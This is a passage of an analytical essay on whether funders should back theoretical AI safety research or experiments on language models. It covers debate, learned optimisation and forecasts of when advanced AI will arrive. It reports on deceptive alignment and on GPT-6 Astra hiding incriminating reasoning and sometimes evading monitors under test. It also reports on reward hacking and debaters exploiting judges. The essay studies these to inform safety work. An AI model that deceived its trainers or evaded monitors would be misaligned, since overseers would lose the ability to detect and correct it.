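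Myers observed in 2019 that hardly any major science funder paid scientists simply to change the focus of their work. The new institute and Iliad's course come close to doing so. The $10 million would come to about $330,000 per mathematician if it paid for one group of 30, and less if it paid for several. This is far below Myers's $4 million, but the institute requires a much smaller commitment, since a professor can attend for a semester and then go home. Mathematicians in the Soviet study needed more than two years to produce a first paper in a new area. A month or a semester is therefore probably too short to judge how good participants will become, though it may be long enough to find out who wants to continue.

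We can't calculate from these examples what share of mathematicians would do good safety research if paid to try, because we don't know how many have tried. News outlets report a Fields medallist's arrival at OpenAI, but they probably wouldn't report an unknown mathematician's return to teaching after a disappointing year. Murfet and Tsimerman also chose to move and had unusual records, so a grant offered to an average mathematician could have quite different results. It is also too early to count Tsimerman as a success, because he has only recently started the job.

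A training programme could produce better evidence if it had more good applicants than places. Researchers could compare equally good applicants who did and didn't get in, as Myers did with grants, and count how many in each group were later doing useful safety work. They would need to wait more than five years, because Myers's effects took about that long to fade. Iliad scheduled the first Intensive for April 2026, so any result is years away. It would also cover only mathematicians willing to apply, who might be a small minority.

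### Moving from experiments to theory

Manheim's premise concerns mathematicians, but the same calculation applies to experimenters who could move into theory. On the 2025 staffing ratio for the narrow definition, and with the assumptions behind the table, a unit of theory would do about 5.2 times as much good as a unit of experiment. An average experimenter would then do more good by switching if they could produce more than 0.19 units of theory. After Resolution has hired 80 people, the same experimenter would need to produce about 1.7 units under the broad definition, much more than the average theorist. The case for retraining engineers as theorists was therefore much stronger before the large grants of 2026 than it will be if Resolution meets its hiring plans.

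Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, has done both experimental and theoretical work, which is a reason to doubt that people divide neatly into theorists and experimenters. He played an important early part at OpenAI and DeepMind in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of training models to behave as people want, and led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. He has also made theoretical contributions to overseeing AI systems through debate, in which models argue with each other and a judge decides. But he is as unusual as Tsimerman, so his career is weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer could prove after a year of study.

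In the Soviet study, the first crossing took about the same time in either direction before 1992, but both groups already knew how to prove theorems, so this can't show whether it is harder for an engineer to learn mathematics or for a mathematician to learn engineering. Mathematics may take longer because it builds on years of earlier courses, though the entry standard at Iliad is lower than some people fear. When a reader asked if a physics degree and some courses on proofs would be enough, a reply on Iliad's behalf said yes and joked that Claude, Anthropic's language model, could fill in the rest. Coding agents may similarly make experiments easier for mathematicians, which would raise the 0.3 in the example.

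### New people or the same people

A grant increases the total amount of safety research only if it brings in someone new or helps existing researchers do more. All seven people Resolution named as its founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute or Timaeus, and more researchers from both were to follow. Murfet's original move from pure mathematics therefore added a researcher to the field, but his latest move didn't. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing for the same people. It doesn't currently plan to recruit or develop people who still need a lot of mentoring, and concedes that this could reduce their opportunities.

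Moving researchers between groups can still be useful. Resolution's founders argue that ideas from separate groups will combine faster if the researchers work in one building and talk every day instead of exchanging results every six months. Each move also opens a position that a newcomer might fill. If Resolution hires 60 people, 40 of them from other safety groups, it directly adds only 20 to the field. If those groups could replace half of the 40 with newcomers, the field would gain 40 people in total. But experienced researchers are hard to replace, and several theory groups have fewer than ten people, so losing two or three could end a project.

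Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, estimate that an American mathematician whose research overlapped completely with Soviet research published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 as a result. That is around a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in that period. Some Americans moved to less prestigious institutions or stopped publishing. Papers by Soviet émigrés roughly replaced those the Americans no longer wrote, and there is no evidence that the total grew much.

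The typical émigré had published in five or six fields, compared with two for the typical American, and the émigrés' students went on to be more productive than others at the same institutions. But university jobs, journal space and readers' attention were limited, so these excellent newcomers mostly took the places of people already there. Counting papers would miss an improvement in quality, so the result is less bleak for mathematics than it sounds.

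In AI safety, money for new jobs has recently grown faster than the number of experienced people who could fill them, whereas American mathematics had gained people without gaining enough jobs. A large grant to a safety organisation that only moves people between employers could add as little to total research as a training course whose graduates find no jobs. Funding jobs and training together is more promising, and Coefficient Giving did this in 2026 by supporting Resolution and Tsimerman's institute.

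Tsimerman isn't evidence that grants attract mathematicians. He had co-written a paper the year before on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity, and his decision to join OpenAI was public before the institute launched. A better test will be how many of the institute's 30 visitors still work on safety after their visit funding ends and they return to their universities.

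## What each kind of research contributes to safety

The earlier examples assumed that language-model safety would be five times as valuable as foundational research if the two fields were the same size. Nobody has measured that number. A reasonable estimate depends on whether results on today's models will hold for far more capable ones, whether experimenters have learned anything from theory that they would otherwise have missed, and how much each kind of work helps people build more powerful AI.

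### Whether results on today's models carry over

Manheim's third premise is that the methods that keep roughly human-level AI in check won't control superintelligence, but he left others to argue for it. Soares had published one version of the argument in July 2022. He expects an AI system's abilities to improve suddenly at some point and extend to many new kinds of problem, but he doesn't expect its good behaviour to extend with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn". In his previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that getting such a system to pursue any chosen goal looks harder than choosing the goal, and that almost nobody was working on the technical problems he considers central.

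Soares compares AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for a long time instincts such as hunger served that end well enough. Humans then built up knowledge far faster than their genes could change, and developed birth control. People understand reproduction much better than their ancestors did, but this hasn't made them want more children. An AI system could likewise have goals that match its makers' intentions only while its abilities are modest.

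The same comparison makes Soares doubt tools for interpreting AI systems, such as a second system trained to report what the first one knows. He imagines scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution and learn to interpret the visual cortex. Their method could work for a very long time and then fail when one species started thinking about abstract mathematics. The second AI system might fail at the equivalent moment, just as the first became dangerous.

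Soares also considers the objection that every step of training could teach a system what its makers want as well as how to achieve it, so that goals and abilities improve together. He replies that the largest gains may come from outside training, since much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks instead of genes. Another objection is that natural selection never tried to make humans value reproduction, so AI developers who do try to instil goals might need only a little cleverness. He answers that every clever idea he has considered looks likely to fail. That is his own judgement, and the comparison with evolution can't settle the matter in his favour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) also used the comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and warned that they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

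Soares's view is hard to test in advance. He doesn't expect the field to get much more warning than it already has, so good results on present models would not change his mind. He also doesn't think theory is on course to solve the problem. He praised a few researchers, including Garrabrant and Kosoy, for working on relevant confusions, but expected such research to take a century at the pace of the previous decade. He thought fifty people might find something that three to six had missed.

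There are also reasons to doubt current alignment methods that don't depend on a sudden jump in ability, because the failures already happen. According to *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a large funder, these methods often shape only a model's surface behaviour, so the model behaves better in familiar situations but not in new or adversarial ones.

Resolution calls most AI companies' approaches "essentially reactive", because the methods work but nobody has a principled account of when they will fail. It wants to prove that a training procedure becomes as safe as required, given enough training time and data. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove results under certain assumptions about training and then make real training match those assumptions as closely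 as possible, rather than prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. Theorists therefore have to argue that a result about an idealised learner will hold for a real one, much as experimenters have to argue that a result about today's model will hold for future models.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for starting from real systems. Anthropic thinks researchers make fast progress only when they can keep checking their ideas against what they are studying. There are too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to explore by thought alone, so a theorist could spend years on a problem that never arises and overlook one that does.

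Anthropic also argues that the experiments need the most advanced models, because large models differ in kind from small ones, the worst problems may appear only near human level, and some safety methods don't work on small models at all. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it builds and sells large models, but the conclusion could still be true. To study dangers before they become serious, Anthropic proposed training harmful tendencies into models too weak to do much damage and measuring how those tendencies change with size. Researchers could then extrapolate to larger models. Soares could answer that this extrapolation would miss a sudden jump.

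The two sides partly agree. Anthropic doesn't expect today's remedies to solve every future problem, and it accepts that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist. They disagree mainly about whether AI will improve gradually enough for each model's failures to give useful warning of the next one's.

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the theory of this problem for many years, told Soares that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had been useful but had run their course, at least for now. His group had turned to a small experiment with images of faces. In the labelled images, the expression always matched a word written on the face. The group then gave the program mismatched images, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The program was meant to recognise that either feature could explain the labels, and to ask a person which one mattered. Armstrong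 said the work had already improved his theoretical understanding. Soares thought the technique was worth having, but didn't see how it would help anyone aim a system whose abilities had suddenly spread.

### What each side can infer from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, contains evidence for both sides. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra can control this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

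Someone who favours experiments can point out that OpenAI measured both changes before release. The evasion appeared mostly when evaluators asked for it, while the model's behaviour in the simulated tasks had improved. OpenAI also added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Step-by-step work is supposed to proceed this way, with researchers finding a weakness and adding a safeguard before anything goes badly wrong.

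Someone who favours theory can reply that a safety method became weaker within one generation of models, as in Soares's story about brain scans. The weakening also makes the fall in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. If evaluators rely partly on written reasoning to notice misbehaviour, some of the fall could come from the model leaving fewer signs of it.

The method could also fail for reasons unrelated to a model's capability. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

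Both inferences are limited. The change from Sol to Astra was small enough for OpenAI to measure, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a sudden jump. If one experimental method is failing, the remedy may be another. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Interpretability is an obvious candidate, and most interpretability research is language-model safety work.

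Doubt about whether results will carry over can affect a funder's decision. Suppose a funder thinks that language-model safety would be five times as valuable as foundational research at equal size if its results carried over, but worthless if they didn't. If the funder puts the chance of carrying over at 60%, the expected ratio falls from five to three. Language-model safety will have three to six times the staff of foundational research if Resolution fills all its positions, so at a ratio of three, with logarithmic returns, the next researcher would do at least as much good in foundational research. But this assumes that theory is certain to apply to future systems. If theory also has only a 60% chance of applying, the ratio returns to five.

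### From theory to experiment: AI safety via debate

Manheim's first premise is that experimenters often investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier. Debate between AI systems, a proposed way to supervise work that people can't judge for themselves, has a long enough history to check this premise against.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, with a reward for whichever one wins. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point that neither debater can overturn, rather than weigh everything about both places. The method depends on the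 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much a debate could achieve in principle. A judge working alone can settle only questions that are quick to answer. If one AI system supplies an answer and evidence, the judge can settle questions whose answers are quick to check. If two perfect debaters argue over many rounds, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

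Counting prime numbers is an example. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two and states how many primes are in each part. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can catch the error by checking whether that number is prime, without repeating the whole count, which would take far too long.

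Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy and said that people and real AI systems would need extensive testing. Language models weren't good enough to debate in 2018, so the researchers ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

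*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in the theory that later emerged in experiments by Beth Barnes in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, even when both know there is one. In the primes example, by contrast, Bob can always work out which half is wrong.

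In their solution, the honest opponent estimates probabilities instead of having to find a flaw. Suppose Alice has written a program too long for anyone to check, and claims that it works. She breaks this claim into smaller ones about the program's parts. Bob, her opponent, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and Alice wins only if she can show that one of his probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob can give low probabilities and she can't show that they are unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest Alice uses.

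The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. A proof can give more confidence than an experiment, but only after someone has checked it.

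### How debate has performed in practice

Experiments on debate have had mixed results, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews. In the first experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text they could not fully access. Later experiments had better results when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate was not consistently better than asking the judge directly.

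In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. In a comparison condition, a single AI system argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions.

| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant change |
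|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| People, one AI system arguing | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |

Debate clearly helped people, though 57.6% is not far above chance. The study also used unfamiliar topics and was designed so that about half the judges started with a wrong general belief. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit extended to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. The results for AI judges are more worrying for companies that want to automate supervision, although *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable finding.

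Evidence on the central claim from 2018 is also mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed, as the claim predicts. But when Carro and colleagues let panels of similar judges discuss a case, the only judge who started with the right answer switched more often than the only judge who started with the wrong one. In panels of dissimilar judges, the opposite happened.

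A safety method also has to work in training, where AI systems have many chances to find a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues mention one experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. They also credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. Debate is therefore a good example of theory setting a research agenda, but that evidence took eight years to produce.

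### From theory to experiment: learned optimisation

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues is about AI systems that search for ways to achieve a goal. Training selects systems that score well, but it doesn't directly determine what goal such a system has. In the paper's example, a program is trained to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching the door, which is always red. It would score the same whether it learned to look for doors or for red things. If it learned to look for red things, it may navigate skilfully to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

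Inner alignment is the problem of making a system's learned goal match the training objective. The more familiar problem, outer alignment, is making the training objective match what people want. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, a system's goal differs from the training objective, but the system understands what training rewards. It behaves well as long as that serves its own goal, so good behaviour in training is no evidence that it will keep behaving well.

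MIRI supported this research, and Garrabrant was a co-author. The paper argues through definitions and examples, so it is a better example of conceptual research than of mathematics.

The 2019 paper's ideas soon reached experimenters. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that recognising a deceptively aligned model would be among the most valuable results interpretability could produce. In its 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences cites the paper when asking how goals form during training. It also asks for related work on goals that seem right in training but go wrong elsewhere (citing Shah and colleagues, 2022) and on controlled settings in which misbehaviour reliably appears (citing a 2024 paper led by Hubinger). The 2019 paper's acknowledgements include Rohin Shah, so some of its influence probably came through personal contact in a small field.

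### Whether experimenters would have found the problems anyway

Researchers probably would have discovered the simpler half of the 2019 paper anyway. Hubinger and colleagues describe inner misalignment as a kind of "reward-result gap", a term Jan Leike and others had already introduced. Machine-learning researchers outside AI safety also noticed that models learn shortcuts. For example, a program can learn to detect collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Anyone who tested such a program on untreated patients would have discovered the problem without a theory of learned goals.

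Deceptive alignment would have been harder to discover by accident because a model looks aligned for as long as the deception works. An experimenter whose model passes every test has no obvious reason to keep looking. Anthropic expected that its methods might one day produce models that pass even very hard tests, and said this could mean that the situation was either very good or among the worst. Researchers needed the concept of deceptive alignment before they could design an experiment to tell the two apart. If no one had proposed it earlier, they might still have arrived at it once language models began to talk about being tested.

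Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the mathematics behind debate to work in 1981 and 1997 on how a limited judge can check arguments between much more powerful opponents. The new step in 2018 was to use it for training AI systems. Someone else might well have made this connection as models became harder to supervise, though perhaps without a theorem about how far the method could go. Irving and his co-authors worked at OpenAI, so debate doesn't show that donors needed to pay for theory. The 2019 paper is better evidence that they did, because MIRI was a nonprofit.

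If experimenters would have found an idea anyway, the theorists deserve credit only for the time saved. Two successful examples also can't show how often theory succeeds, because nobody would have chosen an example that experimenters ignored.

Resolution concedes that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works in the most advanced systems. It had a reason to emphasise past failure, because it was explaining why the field needed a larger organisation. But its founders include theorists from that field, who had no reason to belittle their own work. The 2019 paper doesn't contradict the claim, since it changed what experimenters look for and not how companies train their models.

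Manheim's first premise is therefore true in a limited sense. Theory has given experimenters questions, and sometimes designs to test, but there is little evidence so far that nonprofit theory has made a leading model safer. The best argument for theory may be that theorists could start before there was anything to test. According to Schmidt Sciences, most work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors has been theoretical, and models are only now becoming capable enough for useful experiments.

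### Side effects on capabilities

Research meant to make AI safer can also help people make it more powerful. Manheim expects this to happen less with foundational research than with most safety work.

Language-model safety research does risk advancing capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model both easier to direct and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges the technique's economic value but argues that it was real safety research. Later safety methods depended on it, and companies may invest more in safety if it improves their products. Soares is more suspicious and thinks some newcomers to alignment end up doing capabilities work that is only superficially about safety. He supports interpretability, but part of him expects people to use it to boost capabilities long before it solves the problems he worries about.

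Safety work can also speed up the release of a dangerous system without making it more capable. If researchers remove the failures that customers would notice, a company may release a product that still has rarer and worse failures.

Foundational research can have these effects too. The reader who told Manheim that he had held back several ideas pointed out that search, planning, decision theory and reinforcement learning all affect capabilities, and that separating them from agent foundations is somewhat artificial. He asked how anyone could tell in advance whether studying what planning procedures can do would help someone build a better planner. The same question applies to a theory of learning. Resolution hopes that a better understanding of deep learning will soon change how companies train their most advanced models, and knowing how to influence a model's honesty might also help someone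 improve its skills.

Debate has already had such a side effect. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be roughly as strong as AI trained without safety measures, because otherwise developers would have little reason to use the method. Carro and colleagues mention a later project in which training through debate made a model more accurate at mathematical reasoning.

Manheim's claims are therefore in tension, because the more people can learn about real systems from a theory, the more it can help both experimenters and companies. Work on naturalized induction is probably safe to publish, but it is hard to say how an experimenter would use it. A theory of how networks learn is more useful but riskier. Resolution plans to publish openly by default after checking whether results could be misused, which lowers the risk but depends on reviewers recognising a dangerous result.

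These effects would have to be large to change which research a donor should fund. Suppose the next grant to language-model safety does 10 units of good and 3 of harm by advancing capabilities, and the same grant to foundational research does 5 units of good and 0.5 of harm. Subtracting the harm reduces the advantage of language-model safety from 2 times as much good to about 1.6 times. Its harm would have to exceed 5.5 units, more than half its benefit, before foundational research became the better choice. A donor should also exclude harms that would have happened without the grant, just as with benefits.

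### When each kind raises the other's value

The history of debate suggests that spending on one kind of research changes what a dollar achieves in the other, although the calculations so far have assumed that it doesn't. Theorists proposed a method, experimenters found a weakness in it, and theorists redesigned it. Anthropic likewise says that good experiments often make better theory possible. Resolution gives another example: a proof that the best strategies in a debate are safe is useless if practical training never reaches those strategies.

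Proofs and experiments can also catch different mistakes. If only 10 of 1,000 ideas for making AI safer are sound, a theoretical check that passes 80% of the sound ideas and 10% of the others would leave 8 sound ideas among 107. An experimental check with the same error rates would give the same result on its own. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, using both would leave about 6 sound ideas among 16. This would raise the share of sound ideas from about 7% to 39%, but would reject one or two more sound ideas. The gain would be smaller if theorists and experimenters shared a wrong assumption, such as a bad definition of honesty.

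As a second example, suppose researchers improve a supervision method in rounds. In each round, theorists do $10 million of work on the design, experimenters do $50 million of work testing it, and the next design depends on the results. With the invented budgets from earlier, $30 million a year for theory and $300 million for experiments, a round takes four months of theory and two months of testing.

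Moving $27 million a year from theory to experiments would shorten the testing by about five days, but the theory would then take more than three years. Cutting experiments to $3 million a year would be even worse, because a single round of tests would take almost 17 years. The fastest division is about $102 million for theory and $228 million for experiments, which cuts a full round of theory and testing to under four months. Theory then receives 31% of the money, although it accounts for only 17% of the work.

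A funder should still give each dollar to the field where it does the most good, but now the value of a dollar in one field depends on how much funding the other has. If the experimenters had only $150 million a year, an extra $10 million a year for theory would raise the pace from 1.5 rounds a year to about 1.7. If they had $300 million, the same money would raise it from 2 rounds to 2.4, nearly twice the gain. Manheim used his fourth premise only to answer an objection, but if the two fields depend on each other like this, plentiful money for language-model safety is itself a reason to fund theory. More money for language-model safety makes theory more valuable in absolute terms, so theory also compares better with policy work and other uses of the money.

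The example favors theory too much by assuming that three times the money finishes a piece of theory in a third of the time, which is unlikely when only a few people can do the work. It also applies only to theory that experimenters use. Research on oversight and on how networks learn fits this description fairly well. Resolution predicts that ideas from agent foundations can also be combined with methods for existing language models, but there are few examples. For now, the case for agent foundations depends much more on the argument that results from present models won't carry over to later ones.

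## Research lag and timelines

If methods that work on today's models fail on far more capable ones, somebody has to develop better methods before those systems arrive, because a theorem published after a company has lost control of its AI can't help that company. Research lag is the time from funding a project to having results that work in a real system. This lag can be long for theory, as the eight years of work on debate show.

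Results can also go out of date. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. A finding about today's models therefore helps only if it still holds when dangerous systems arrive.

### An example with invented dates

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the critical systems, meaning the ones that safety research has to make safe, will arrive within two years, a 35% chance that they will arrive in two to seven years, a 15% chance in seven to ten years, and a 40% chance after that.

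A theory that takes ten years to become usable is ready before the critical systems arrive in 40% of cases, compared with 90% for an experimental method that takes two years. But if companies change how they build models and the method stops working after year seven, it helps only when those systems arrive between years two and seven, which is 35% of cases.

If the theory and the method would do equal good whenever they helped, the funder should choose the method if it will last and, by a narrow margin, the theory if the method will expire. Usually the funder can't tell in advance which will happen, and should choose the theory only if the method has less than about a 9% chance of lasting. If the method has an even chance of lasting, it helps in 62.5% of cases, and the theory must do about 1.6 times as much good as the method when it helps to be an equally good choice.

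The answer depends heavily on the dates. The table adds a shorter and a longer set of invented probabilities.

| Timeline | Within 2 years | Years 2–7 | Years 7–10 | Later | Theory helps | Lasting method helps | Expiring method helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | 10% | 35% | 15% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 35% |
| Long | 2% | 10% | 8% | 80% | 80% | 98% | 10% |

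To match a lasting method, the theory must do 3.3 times as much good on the short timeline, but only 1.2 times as much on the long one. On the long timeline, the theory is eight times as likely to help as an expiring method.

The example overstates the value of theory in one way, because theories can go out of date too. If the theory has only a 60% chance of applying to the systems people actually build, the 40% in the middle row falls to 24%. The example also understates the value of theory in another way, because a ten-year programme may produce useful concepts long before it ends, as Manheim expects.

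### What forecasters expect

The best-known forecasts of short timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

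In August the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates only slightly. It had extrapolated three trends: the length of coding tasks that models can finish, how much AI speeds up engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased them. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the group's model was overconfident and lowered its probabilities.

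The forecast timelines shortened sharply in November, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. The researchers concluded that AI development there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a newsletter post from the same month, reports that Eli Lifland, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, responded by moving his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The post agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

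This evidence warrants caution. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, and Anthropic redacted the most important data. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that the usual tests favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the popular forecasts imply.

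Other forecasters expect to wait much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is based on an April and May survey of AI experts and people with unusually good forecasting records. The estimate from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is closer to the AI Futures Project's. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, but he has since changed his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also said he uses some urgent language to get governments and the public to take the subject seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies risks to humanity's future, recommends "broad" timelines that give real weight to both early and late dates.

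| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can take over AI research | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | none reported |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | development as fast as is technically feasible |
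| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away | none |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

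Some of the spread comes from different definitions, since an AI that can take over AI research may still do legal work poorly. But the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is about as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, and the dates are roughly 20 years apart. Most of that gap must be real disagreement, although the institute's panel answered before METR's report came out. The panel's unconditional median would be later than 2050, because the typical member gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive this century.

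The short row in the earlier table roughly suits a funder who trusts the AI Futures Project, and the long row roughly suits one who trusts the institute's panel. A funder who can't decide could give all three rows equal weight. The theory would then help in 45% of cases, a lasting method in 79% and an expiring method in 25%.

### Manheim's replies to the short-timelines objection

The objection to foundational research is that its results will come too late. Manheim replies that timelines are uncertain, that short timelines hurt every approach, and that policy may give researchers more time.

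Ord is right that timelines are uncertain, and this is enough to show that slow research isn't pointless. He applied the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes him about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive before then at 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He lists foundational research among the slow projects that can be worth starting. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to have an effect, it would remain the best about half the time after considering them.

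But uncertainty also gives a funder a reason to put extra weight on early dates. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so with diminishing returns each extra piece of work matters more. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that, using the median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

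- They thought early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- They thought present work 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, because people can see it more clearly.
- They expected the late problem to receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable even though early arrival was much less likely. The guesses varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 times for the total amount of work.

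That calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the field keeps growing exponentially. The late problem then came out about 1.5 times as valuable. A theory group that trains students and draws in mathematicians could therefore be worth funding in case the problem arrives late, even if the group's first theorems are useless.

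In an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. One reply to his case for broad timelines was that work designed for short timelines usually remains useful if timelines prove long, whereas work designed for long timelines is less useful if they prove short. If so, theory should get a smaller share than the probability of late arrival alone would suggest.

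Manheim's second reply, that short timelines hurt every approach, is also true, but they hurt some more than others. Between the middle row and the short row of the earlier table, the theory loses more than 60% of its chance of helping, a lasting method loses 44%, and an expiring method loses about 14%. In this example, short timelines hurt theory more than experiments, which matters to a funder dividing money between them.

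The reply about policy is stronger than it may seem from the forecasts. In August, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast development at the fastest technically feasible pace, so its dates leave out any slowdown by governments or companies. A funder has to account for that possibility separately.

Suppose policy has a 20% chance of delaying the critical systems by five years, and arrival dates are spread evenly within each period of the table. On the short timeline, the theory's chance of being ready in time rises from 15% to about 18%, while a lasting method's chance rises from 50% to 60%. With a ten-year delay, the theory's chance rises to 32%, and the method's is still 60%. Theory therefore benefits much more from a long pause than from a short one. Any pause that freezes model development would also keep experimental results valid for longer.

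Even without a pause, theory might get extra time if human-level AI doesn't quickly lead to superintelligence. Manheim hopes for a decade or even two of safe human-level AI. Suppose the table's dates are for human-level AI and superintelligence follows ten years later. A theory that takes ten years to develop and is needed only for superintelligence would be ready in every case, even on the short timeline.

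Forecasters with short timelines mostly reject such a gap. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, an AI that could take over AI research would soon build its own superintelligent successors. The AI Futures Project made very fast jumps less likely in its August model, because a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better training method. In only a quarter of the simulations for his own forecast, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. Six months is much shorter than Manheim's decade, so Manheim's case for theory on short timelines depends on a long pause or an unusually slow transition to superintelligence.

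### Research that more people can't speed up

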